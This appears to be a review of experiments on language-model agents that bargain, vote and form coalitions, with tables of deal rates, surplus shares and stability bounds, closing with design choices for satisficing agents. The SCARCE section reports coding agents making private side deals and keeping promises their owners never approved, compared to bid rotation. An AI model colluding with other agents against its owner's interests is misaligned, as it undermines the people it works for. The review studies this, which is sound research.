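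| | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | All models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, after discounting | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Negotiations ending in a loss for one side | 0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 0% |

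The agents lost between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus to delay, depending on the discount factors. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, since a round between two programs takes only seconds. But a maximiser told that delay reduces its payoff would settle sooner. The models did respond somewhat to discounting. When Liang and Xu removed it from the prompt, negotiations between equally patient agents lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02.

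Sellers' opening offers help explain the delay. They averaged 60.5 units, about midway between the best orders for high-demand and low-demand buyers. If demand is normally distributed with the standard deviation of 10 given in the prompts, an order of 60 creates a surplus of about 1,795 out of a possible 2,161 with a high-demand buyer, and 595 out of 961 with a low-demand buyer. The agents then needed more rounds to find a better order. Stronger models searched for longer and got closer to the maximum.

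An agent that searches until a deal is good enough resembles a satisficer, but an agent that wants the best deal and can't work out the equilibrium might search the same way. Buyers' openings were much closer to equilibrium. When buyers moved first, the high-demand type asked for 77.8 units on average and the low-demand type for 41.6.

The loss-making deals are better explained as mistakes than as low aspirations, because the prompts told both sides to reject any deal that would lose them money. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a deal 36 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-14B's 20 percent, and those of Gemini-2.5-Flash, the only baseline model that reasons before answering, 3 percent. In most of these deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale. Flagship models made no such deals with copies of themselves and only three in 1,440 negotiations with other providers'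 flagships, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

The agents also divided the surplus more equally than maximisers would. When the buyer's discount factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13 percent, but the agents playing buyer got 40 percent. When the discount factors are reversed, the equilibrium gives the buyer 91 percent, but the agents got 71 percent. The change in patience moved the division in the predicted direction, but by 31 points instead of 78. Proposers in committee experiments similarly respond to the rules but take less than the equilibrium predicts. GPT-5.2 often referred to fair splits in its written reasoning, but random errors could also pull average shares towards the middle.

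### Why one model's results don't carry over to another

The models in Liang and Xu's experiment bargained differently from one another, whereas maximisers with the same information, payoffs and patience should all bargain alike if they play the same equilibrium. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Provider | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline |
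|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Google | 54% | 51% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 91% | 67% | 53% |

Averaged over the three models, buyers got 40 percent with OpenAI, 50 percent with Google and 70 percent with Alibaba. The order was the same when the agents could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language can't fully explain it.

Qwen3-Max took 91 percent of the surplus as a buyer against its own copy, which could reflect weak selling rather than strong buying. As a seller against the other two flagships, it kept only 27 percent. Gemini-3-Pro divided the surplus almost equally with its own copy, but took 67 percent as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller against the others. Its first offers claimed between 82 and 92 percent of the surplus, which gained it little against a copy that did the same.

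Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 got a 52 percent share when buying from GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini got 35 percent when buying from GPT-5.2. Capability predicted results less reliably across providers. When two flagship models swapped roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 points. Predicting a deal therefore requires knowing both models and which one is selling.

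### Patience as an instruction

Patience, set by the discount factors in the prompt, affected the division more than anything else Liang and Xu varied in the main negotiations. Buyer type, who moved first, patience and model tier together explained only 15 percent of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for nine tenths of that.

An owner can choose the discount factor in an agent's prompt, and it need not reflect how much the owner really loses from delay. Liang and Xu tested prompts that gave one agent a discount factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, while its opponent's stayed at 0.9. Both agents saw both figures. Liang and Xu then calculated what the first agent's owner would have earned at the owner's true discount factor.

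When the models' true patience was 0.9, all nine earned the most on average as sellers if the prompt stated that figure accurately, but only four did as buyers. The other five earned more as buyers when the prompt understated their patience. With a prompted figure of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more and GPT-5-mini 234 more, which are large gains when the whole surplus is 961 or 2,161.

When the true figure for patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt overstated it. As buyers, four models did best with the true figure, three with a higher one and two with a lower one.

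In Rubinstein's model, an agent that seems more patient gets a larger share. The sellers that gained from exaggerated patience fit this prediction, but the buyers that gained from seeming impatient do not. The gains are probably overstated, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results. They also didn't test what happens when both owners choose their prompts strategically.

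### What deal rates hide

When two language models bargain, a good result for one may only mean that the other bargained badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, therefore had 13 models negotiate prices with a simulated opponent. The researchers knew the opponent's limit price, urgency and bargaining style, but the models did not. In this test, TERMS-Bench, each model played the same 1,800 negotiations. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, which are one major version behind.

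The table gives results for some of the agents when a mutually acceptable price existed. The last column counts a missed deal as zero.

| Agent | Deals reached | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% |
| Rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit | 99.9% | 39% |
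| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% |

Doubao reached slightly more deals than Claude Opus 4.6 but earned much less from them. The fixed rule reached as many deals as Doubao without any reasoning. Deal rate is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. When no acceptable price existed, the models almost never made a deal, so they were not agreeing to everything.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better information would help. They calculated the best strategy against the simulated opponent and measured how far each model fell short of it. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the opponent's possible limits, urgency and styles closed only 1 percent of this gap, while revealing the actual ones closed all of it. The model could therefore choose well against a known opponent but barely used correct probabilities, which an expected-utility maximiser relies on. Claude Opus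 4.6 and Grok 4.20 used them somewhat better, closing 18 percent of their gaps.

All 13 models earned less when the opponent's messages gave clues to its bargaining style, although the difference was clearly larger than chance for only nine. Such clues should never lower a maximiser's average earnings, because it could ignore them if they were no use. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower earnings to the models conceding too much to friendly opponents and responding badly to pressure.

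Each model had a stable bargaining style across opponents. Some opened with ambitious prices and held them, while others conceded or accepted early. This consistency makes a particular model version more predictable, but it doesn't show that the model follows an aspiration rule. The bargaining rules also prevented agents from withdrawing concessions, so the test could not show whether good offers led them to raise their demands.

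### Fixed openings and costly refusals

Some models return to the same figure in very different situations. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house with copies of themselves. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, all now about two generations behind. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in an earlier experiment typically agreed on $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically agreed on $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain.

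Buyers played by all four models opened at about $225,000, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a failure to judge how much room there was to bargain. But the published buyer prompts set a target of $225,000, so the models may just have followed instructions. Shah and colleagues' measure of opening offers is also doubtful, because it comes from a curve fitted to the whole negotiation. In the human negotiations, the curve puts the buyer's opening offer above the seller's. That would normally mean an immediate deal, yet these negotiations took more than five turns.

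The fitted curves are more useful for describing concessions. They are S-shaped, so they can represent a bargainer who holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues score each curve from 0, for steady concessions throughout, to 1, for a single short burst. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72 when they bargained in words. The models scored between 0.56 and 0.74 as sellers, but only between 0.01 and 0.39 as buyers. The same model could therefore concede much like a person when selling and quite differently when buying.

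The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. Some prompts described a seller with many interested buyers and no hurry, and others described a seller who needed cash in a recession. When the prompts included details of the house, three of the four models reached the same median price for both sellers. With o4-mini, the seller who needed cash got more ($235,000) than the seller with many buyers ($226,300). This is only moderate evidence against maximising, because the seller's stated minimum was $225,000 in both prompts.

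Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four models, all small. Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of models, and their results contradict this conclusion.

A newer model also opened with a fixed offer in an experiment at the University of Osaka. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports how 78 people divided 100 points with one another or with GPT-5.4, which is now one major version behind. The two sides took turns making up to three offers, with discount factors of 0.6 for the first mover and 0.4 for the second.

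In the final stage, the first mover can keep almost everything, so it would accept no less than 60 in the second stage. That leaves the second mover 40, which is worth 16 in the first stage. A selfish maximiser would therefore open by offering 16 as first mover, and would accept 16 as second mover.

GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers, which made it highly predictable and about as generous as people were to one another. As a responder, it rejected 41 offers, all below 50. In 40 of these cases, its counter-offer would have left it with less than it had refused. Its counter-offers gave the person between 58 and 59 points on average, close to the 60 that a maximiser would offer at that stage, but it refused opening offers that a maximiser would have accepted.

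### How people treat an AI

People in the Osaka experiment offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They accepted about 86 percent of offers below 50, whether the offer came from a person or from GPT-5.4. These results come from a condition in which nobody received the points that GPT-5.4 earned.

In another condition, the AI's earnings could become part of another participant's payment. People then accepted 98 percent of the AI's offers below 50, but they did not offer the AI significantly more. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders wanted to avoid harming another person. This explanation is somewhat uncertain, because participants were told that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings.

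Commercial agents usually bargain for a person or firm, so the second condition is closer to how people will encounter them. Its result suggests that people may reject fewer of an agent's offers if they know that someone stands to benefit. But each condition had only 26 participants, mostly undergraduates, and the AI nearly always offered 40. People might respond differently to an agent that offered 16.

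### The case that reasoning agents reach equilibrium

These experiments mostly concern separate negotiations. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that agents can still approach equilibrium if they play the same game with each other repeatedly. Each agent uses past play to estimate how likely its opponent is to be following each possible strategy, picks one of those strategies at random in proportion to its probability, and plays the best response to it, rather than maximising expected utility.

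This lowers the agent's payoff at first, but the loss shrinks with evidence. Suppose an agent gives one strategy a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. Two random picks made with these probabilities would differ 18 percent of the time. Kang proves that, judged by the agent's own beliefs, the loss is at most 18 percent of the range of possible payoffs. If the first probability rises to 99 percent, the maximum loss falls to about 2 percent of that range.

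Kang proves that such agents eventually play in a way that is close to an equilibrium. The proof requires several conditions.

- The same agents play forever and see one another's actions.
- Each agent considers a limited list of strategies that includes the one its opponent is really using.
- Past play eventually rules out any strategy that would call for a different response.
- The agents actually carry out the best response they have chosen.

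The theorem also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. The basic version assumes everyone knows the payoffs, but Kang extends it to agents that learn their own payoffs from noisy results.

Kang cites research in which language models update their predictions roughly as probability theory requires. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that none of the leading models' stated beliefs about an opponent became more accurate over ten rounds. But ten rounds may be too few, and a model may bargain better than its stated beliefs suggest.

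Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model that is now one generation behind, in five repeated games against copies of itself. As predicted, agents that planned ahead could sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards and punishments, while agents that predicted only the next move generally could not. In the planning agents, the language model chose the opponent's likely strategy from a short list, and a separate procedure compared possible responses and selected the best. The experiment therefore shows what a language model can do with an optimiser attached, which is a weaker result than Kang's title suggests.

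Even if all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't determine how agents will divide the gains, because repeated games usually have many equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, and so is cooperation if patient agents punish anyone who defects. The theorem also doesn't limit how long agents might need to settle. It doesn't conflict with Liang and Xu's findings, since their agents negotiated only one contract at a time.

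### How to test for an aspiration rule

Language-model agents often look like satisficers because they accept reasonable offers, stop before reaching the best deal and favour moderate shares. But an agent that follows an aspiration rule must also adjust its aspiration level with experience. GPT-5.4's steady offers of 40 could come from an aspiration level, a taste for fairness or a habit learned from human writing. The Osaka experiment can't show whether any aspiration level would adjust, because the model had no memory of earlier rounds.

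A better test would vary an agent's past earnings and its current alternatives separately. Suppose an agent receives a single take-it-or-leave-it offer for dividing 100, and both sides get the same fallback if it refuses. Before the offer, it sees a record of its earlier deals and is told that they have no bearing on this one. The table shows the lowest offer each type of agent would accept. The fairness-minded maximiser values an outcome at its own payoff minus half of any amount by which its partner gets more.

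| Agent | Earned 50 before, fallback 20 | Earned 40 before, fallback 20 | Earned 50 before, fallback 30 | Earned 40 before, fallback 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish maximiser | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Fairness-minded maximiser | 35 | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Satisficer that aims for its past average | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Agent that always insists on 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only the satisficer responds to its past earnings, and both maximisers respond to the fallback. To tell a satisficer from a noisy agent, researchers would need to repeat each offer many times, which is practical with software. Fu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 100 separate replies to every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, but did not vary its past earnings.

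The prompts should not name a target, unlike Shah and colleagues' buyer prompts, because the agent might just repeat it. Another test could give the agent a run of poor offers and then a run of good ones, to see whether its lowest acceptable offer falls and then recovers. An owner who has told an agent to follow an aspiration rule could use the same tests to check that it does.

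## How language-model agents form coalitions and vote on deals

An agent that bargains in a group has to predict several votes, choose partners and decide whether to keep its promises to them. Researchers have tested language models in groups less often than in pairs. In the experiments so far, some models reliably vote for deals that are better for them than their fallback options, but are much worse at proposing deals that others will vote for.

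### One offer and three votes

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a single final offer from a list of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, every group received its fallback.

GPT-4.1 first played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each list had eight plans, and only one would benefit all three groups. Ali ran every game under both majority rule and unanimity, with two versions of the discussion before the final offer, which gave 24 offers for each rule.

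Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each of those left one group with less than its fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Unanimity therefore prevented losses, but mostly by blocking deals, which left every group with its fallback.

The majority result is roughly what Baron and Ferejohn's model would suggest. The unanimity result is harder to reconcile with maximising. Only one plan could pass if everyone voted for gains and against losses, and GPT-4.1 proposed it in two of 24 attempts. An agent picking plans at random would have proposed it three times on average.

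Ali then simplified the lists to four plans and switched to Qwen3-Next-80B. All of these games required unanimous agreement. Before the proposer made its offer, the representative that would lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for a different plan by name. One game had these payoffs.

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (requested) | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
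| 2 (offered) | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| 3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered plan 2, the requesting party voted no, and the proposer ended up with 41. Plan 4 would have given it 57.

In each of 60 games, two copies of the proposer made an offer. Both were reminded that the offer needed three yes votes, but only one was given the number of groups that would gain under each plan. This count raised the number of mutually beneficial deals from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60, an increase of 42 percentage points (95 percent interval, 19 to 59). In 26 games only the copy with the count got such a deal, and in one game only the copy without it did.

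### Voting by threshold

The voters never saw the counts. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 offers that would have left it below its fallback. The agents seem to apply a threshold, because their answers switched from always no to always yes at one payoff. A noisy agent would sometimes have accepted a small loss or refused a small gain.

The representative's threshold for voting yes was its fallback, not the payoff it had asked for. In 16 of the 37 deals, the proposer chose the compromise that favoured itself, and the requesting party still voted yes. A party that held to its request as an aspiration level would have voted no.

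These votes can't distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser, because with one vote and no later offer, a selfish maximiser also accepts anything above its fallback and refuses anything below it. The task was also easy, since each voter saw its payoff from the offer next to its fallback. Ali picked this model partly because it had cast all 12 decisive votes correctly in a screening test, so its perfect record doesn't show that other models would vote equally well.

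### Why good plans never reached a vote

In all 60 games, the requesting party asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, so a proposer could have had a deal every time by putting that request to a vote. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would have offered such a plan half the time. Qwen offered one in 10 percent of games without the counts and in 52 percent with them, about the same as chance. In the game above, picking at random would have earned the proposer 47.5 on average, compared with the 41 it got.

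The proposer seems to have looked for its own highest payoff without working out how the others would vote. Ali's replay of the earlier GPT-4.1 games provides some further evidence for this. It added an aid that counted the groups that would gain and told the proposer to assume that representatives vote for gains and against losses. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, the number of compromise proposals rose from one to nine, although nobody voted on the new proposals.

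Even with the counts, Qwen didn't become a maximiser. A maximiser that predicted the votes would always have offered the compromise that paid it more, but Qwen offered that compromise in only 14 of 60 games and the requested plan in 17. Ali notes that Qwen may just have chosen any plan marked with a three.

GPT-4.1 is about two generations behind OpenAI's current models, and Qwen3-Next is one generation behind Alibaba's. Newer models may predict votes better. Ali's design is a good way to test this because it records the request, the offer and the votes separately. From the votes alone, the requesting party would seem to be the obstacle.

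### Holding out for more than the fallback

Threshold voting is less reliable when deals are more complicated. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate over five issues for up to 15 rounds. A deal needed four votes, including the proposer's, and one party secretly wanted no deal, so the other four usually all had to agree. The table shows how often groups of each model reached a deal, and how often they reached one that a party had accepted even though it was worth less to that party than its fallback.

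| Model | Any deal | Deal accepted below a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The model that made the most deals also made the most bad ones. Both models tested with and without reasoning accepted far fewer bad deals when they reasoned before answering.

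Two of the four honest parties were told to aim for more than their fallback and to concede only as evidence built up that the others were unlikely to offer more, which resembles an aspiration rule. These hard bargainers refused 72 percent of the offers that beat their fallback when Gemini played them, and 81 percent when Grok did. One agent reasoned that it could still hold out for a deal worth 92 to it instead of accepting one worth 77. Groups that reached a deal took more than 12 rounds on average.

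More than half of the Gemini and Grok games ended without a deal, even though every game had at least one deal that would have been better for all four honest parties than their fallbacks. Holding out probably contributed to this, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Sarker and colleagues also tested groups with only one hard bargainer, but in different games. Agreement was more common than in the earlier games for Grok and less common for Gemini.

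Information about the saboteur helped some agents concede. When Grok agents kept trust scores for one another and had instructions on how to use them, agreement rose by 9 to 23 points, and hard bargainers refused fewer acceptable offers. The scores alone made no significant difference, so, as in Ali's experiment, the agents needed help to use the information they had.

### Choosing teams with a margin of error

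In these voting games the agents had no choice of group. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let six agents move between teams that answered questions together. Two agents used GPT-4, two used Claude 3 Opus and two used Llama 3. Each had a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The value of a team with k members is

v(S) = (best maths + best facts + best logic)/3 − 0.15k^1.3,

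where the last term is the cost of coordination. Members share the value equally. One agent can move in each round, and the aim is a Nash-stable partition, where nobody wants to move.

A Nash-stable partition does not always exist. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, but each earns 0.32 if they form a coalition. The weak agent joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows it again.

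The agents also make mistakes. Guo and colleagues assume that an agent reliably picks the better of two teams only if its payoffs differ by more than a margin ε, which they measured at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3. This is a form of noisy choice, and "reliably" overstates how accurate the agents are near that margin. In the noisy-choice formula, with λ set to 1/ε, an agent facing a gap of exactly ε picks the better team 73 percent of the time.

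Their first theorem guarantees that a stable partition exists and can be found quickly. Among other conditions, it requires ε to be less than half of δ, the smallest nonzero difference between the payoffs an agent could get from two teams. Guo and colleagues put δ at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04. The measured margins are at least three times that limit. The published scores imply an even stricter limit. By the formula above, the first GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with the first Claude agent, a difference of 0.003.

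The second theorem drops this condition and relies on consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. It states that

P(stable) ≥ p^K × q^(N−K) × γ,

where N is the number of comparisons the agents make and K is the number of close ones. The agents are consistent with probability p on close comparisons and q on easy ones, and γ is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable partition. With 5 close comparisons, 10 easy ones, p = 0.86, q = 0.98 and γ = 0.90, the bound is 35 percent.

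Guo and colleagues compared three ways of asking an agent whether it wanted to move. In standard prompting, they asked directly. In chain-of-thought prompting, they asked the agent to reason step by step. In their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, they told it to compare the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate each team's performance and coordination costs, and then choose. The last column of the table gives the bound for each method's consistency, with the other values unchanged.

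| Prompting method | Consistency | Stable partitions | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64% | 41.8% | 8% |
| Chain-of-thought | 74% | 58.4% | 16% |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 86% | 73.2% | 35% |

The observed rates are all above the bound, but this is a weak test because Guo and colleagues took their estimate of γ, 0.90, from the same experiment. The theorem guarantees a γ of only about 0.38, which lowers the bound for Coalition-of-Thought to 14 percent. Putting agents into teams at random exceeded that bound, producing stable partitions 28 percent of the time.

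The bound also multiplies the probabilities as if the decisions were independent, but an agent that overrates one partner will probably do so in every comparison involving that partner. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such correlations could make the true bound higher or lower.

They conclude that stability depends more on agents' consistency than on the accuracy of their choices. The data can't separate the two effects, because prompts that made agents more consistent also made their choices more accurate. Across five conditions, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.99.

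### Stable by whose measure?

A more serious problem is that the value formula can leave every agent best off alone. In a worked example with three agents, Guo and colleagues calculate that two of them would get about 0.10 each as a pair and that all three together would get 0.02 each. The paper doesn't give the payoffs for working alone, but the formula makes these 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34. The only stable partition is therefore the one in which all three agents stay apart.

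The same is true of the six agents in the main experiment. Each would earn more than 0.5 alone, less than 0.2 in any pair, and even less in a larger team. The difference exceeds every measured margin, so by Guo and colleagues' definition the agents should reliably leave any team they are in. But the teams in the experiment averaged 2.1 members.

The way the experiment measured stability explains this. Guo and colleagues asked each agent whether it would rather join another team or be alone, and counted the partition as stable if none wanted to move. The 73.2 percent therefore means that the agents usually said they were content, not that their partition was stable under the formula. They may have judged coordination to be much less of a burden than it is in the formula.

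The results are reasonable evidence that a structured prompt makes an agent's stated preferences steadier, but not that language models find stable coalitions. Even with Coalition-of-Thought, the share of stable partitions fell from 82 percent with four agents to 57 percent with ten. The models also date from 2024 and are at least two generations behind current ones.

### Alliances that agents make for themselves

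Agents can also form coalitions without being prompted to consider them. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents worked on separate programming tasks while sharing one machine. Each had a deadline and a budget of credits. In every round, agents that needed the machine bid for a place in the queue, could send private messages, and then voted on the order. Under their instructions, the order was to depend mainly on the bids.

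Some agents traded favours anyway. Two GLM-5.3 agents tied for first place, and one gave way in return for the other's promise of support the next time they tied. They tied again a round later, and the other agent kept its promise. Another agent wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment."

Three language models classified the agents' behaviour. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which they found each type. Loyalty means giving up a better option to keep an arrangement, and exclusion means favouring a partner over a rival with a similar claim.

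| Model | Exchange of favours | New coalition | Loyalty | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

The other four models, which were older or smaller, formed no coalitions. GPT-5.6 Luna formed none even when it used more reasoning.

These agents rewarded one another for what had happened in earlier rounds, so their strategies were not stationary. When GLM-5.3 agents couldn't remember earlier rounds, their coalitions, loyalty and exchanges of favours all disappeared. An observer who sees only the current bids would therefore mispredict some of the votes.

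"Coalition" is a loose term here, because the judges counted any explicit arrangement about future rounds and the agents didn't pool their earnings. In one example, the agents agreed to the order their bids already implied and promised to consider each other's needs later. Many arrangements faded as the agents began to outbid one another. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3.

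Kumar and colleagues show that an agent may give up something its owner wants in order to keep a promise the owner never approved. They compare taking turns at the front of the queue to bid rotation, in which supposed competitors agree who will win each auction. They have not established whether the agents' arrangements helped or harmed the group.

Language-model agents also kept their promises in a game of conquest where players could make private, non-binding deals. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that people were significantly less reliable partners than the agents. The agents accepted 67.6 percent of deals without a counter-offer, compared with 56.3 percent for people. Changing the prompts to alter how the agents negotiated raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 percent.

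### Drafting the compromise

If agents vote well but propose badly, a mediator could write the proposals for them. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates such a mediator for groups writing a shared text. Each simulated agent has an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. The mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a new sentence for them to unite around. In the simplest version, an agent accepts if the new sentence is closer in meaning to its ideal than the status quo is. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority of the agents.

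GPT-3.5 wrote the compromises. The best version asked it for ten sentences combining the two coalitions' positions, then chose the one closest to the average of those positions, with more weight given to the larger coalition. This version took 4.8 rounds on average to build a majority, compared with 7.5 when GPT-3.5 wrote one combined sentence and 41.8 when the proposals were random sentences. Generating several drafts and checking them against the agents' preferences therefore reduced the number of rounds needed, and Briman and colleagues report the same pattern with GPT-4o Mini.

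The agents in these simulations were formulas, not language models, and the mediator knew all their ideal sentences. Real negotiators might hide or exaggerate what they want. A majority is enough to end the process, so the mediator need not consult everyone. In one example, agents B and C unite around a compromise without agent A being asked. A would also have preferred it to the status quo, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that. Under unanimity, as in Ali's games, a mediator would have to find a draft that everyone prefers to the fallback. Briman and colleagues didn't test this.

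### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared aspiration-guided and maximising language-model agents in the same coalition game. The closest work has some of the parts needed for such a comparison.

- *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023) includes "greedy" agents that are told to maximise their score but to keep the deal above their minimum threshold. The game has six parties, and as *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) explains, at least five must pass their thresholds for a deal to succeed. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) gives the exact scoring rule, which checks the final proposal against the parties' private scores. The threshold is therefore part of the scoring, and success doesn't show how the agents themselves would vote.
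- *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) sets a negotiator that gradually lowers its aspiration beside a benchmark that searches all possible contracts. Both are formal models, and they negotiate contracts instead of forming coalitions.
- Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built Selten's aspiration adaptation into a small language model that chooses between actions in computer security. The model also refuses every option if each would break a fixed minimum. When the priorities changed, it adjusted correctly in 47 of 48 pairs of cases, compared with 35 for a similar model that read the priorities in its prompt. On a separate set of 200 cases the prompted model did slightly better overall. Neither model bargained with anyone.

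An experiment could use the unequal game to compare agents that follow an aspiration rule with agents that try to maximise expected payoff, using the same underlying model for both. In theory, very patient maximisers should earn somewhat more in total than agents that make the separating demands and choose partners at random. Mixing the two types would test whether agents that hold out for their demands get left out of coalitions.

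The experimenters would have to check that the agents follow the two rules. Ali told every representative to get the best payoff for its group, but without the counts, only two of 60 proposers offered the plan that would have achieved it.

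## Design choices for agents that bargain on someone's behalf

An owner who sends an agent to bargain has to decide what it should aim for, what limits it should have and which model should run it. The owners together, or whoever runs the marketplace, must also set rules for making proposals, voting and ending the negotiation.

| Choice | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Maximise, pass a threshold, hit a target | The goal may leave out something the owner cares about |
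| Mandate | Opening target, floor, patience, manner | An opponent may extract the figures |
| Model | More or less capable | The owner may not notice poor results |
| Proposals | Random proposer, turns, stated demands, mediator | The proposer often gains an advantage |
| Votes | Majority, unanimity, majority with compensation | Majorities can impose losses, and single voters can block good deals |
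| Information | Nothing, counts of who gains, full payoffs | Figures that reveal good deals also reveal weak positions |
| Ending | First deal, deadline, random end, exit fee | The rule may lock in a poor deal or leave none |
| Outside checks | Message rules, refusal below the fallback | A program can check only what someone has defined |

Predictability affects nearly every row. Partners waste fewer offers on an agent they can predict, and an overseer can tell when it departs from its instructions. But opponents can also exploit predictability. If they know the agent's concession schedule, for example, they can wait for its lowest price.

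### Maximise, satisfice or hit a target

The simplest instruction is to maximise a score, but an agent that does this will give up anything the score leaves out. An agent scored only on price might push a small supplier into a contract that the supplier can't fulfil. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure usually stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

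A satisficer has less reason than a maximiser to take extreme actions. The same is true of a quantilizer, a related design that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes as picking at random from the top few percent of actions by expected value. But a satisficer can still choose an extreme action, since the action with the highest payoff also passes any threshold the agent can reach. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that a satisficer able to rewrite itself could meet its goal by becoming a maximiser.

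The aspiration level also has to be realistic, because an agent whose level is set too high never settles on a partner. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learner that scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by the amount its payoff is above or below the aspiration level. Suppose an agent has made 80 percent of its deals with partner A and 20 percent with partner B, and both pay 50 on average. With an aspiration level of 40, A scores 8 and B scores 2, so the agent stays with A. With a level of 60, A scores −8 and B scores −2, so the agent switches to B, and it will return to A once it has tried B more often than A.

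SatisfIA's agents aim for a target or a range and try not to end up above or below it. The project's example is a climate-managing system told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. SatisfIA calls such goals aspirations, but they differ from a satisficer's aspiration level, which is only a minimum.

### How a target-based agent chooses

Suppose an agent has two actions, worth 2 and 10, and a target of 5. Neither action gives 5, so the agent mixes them and chooses the second with probability

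(5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 3/8.

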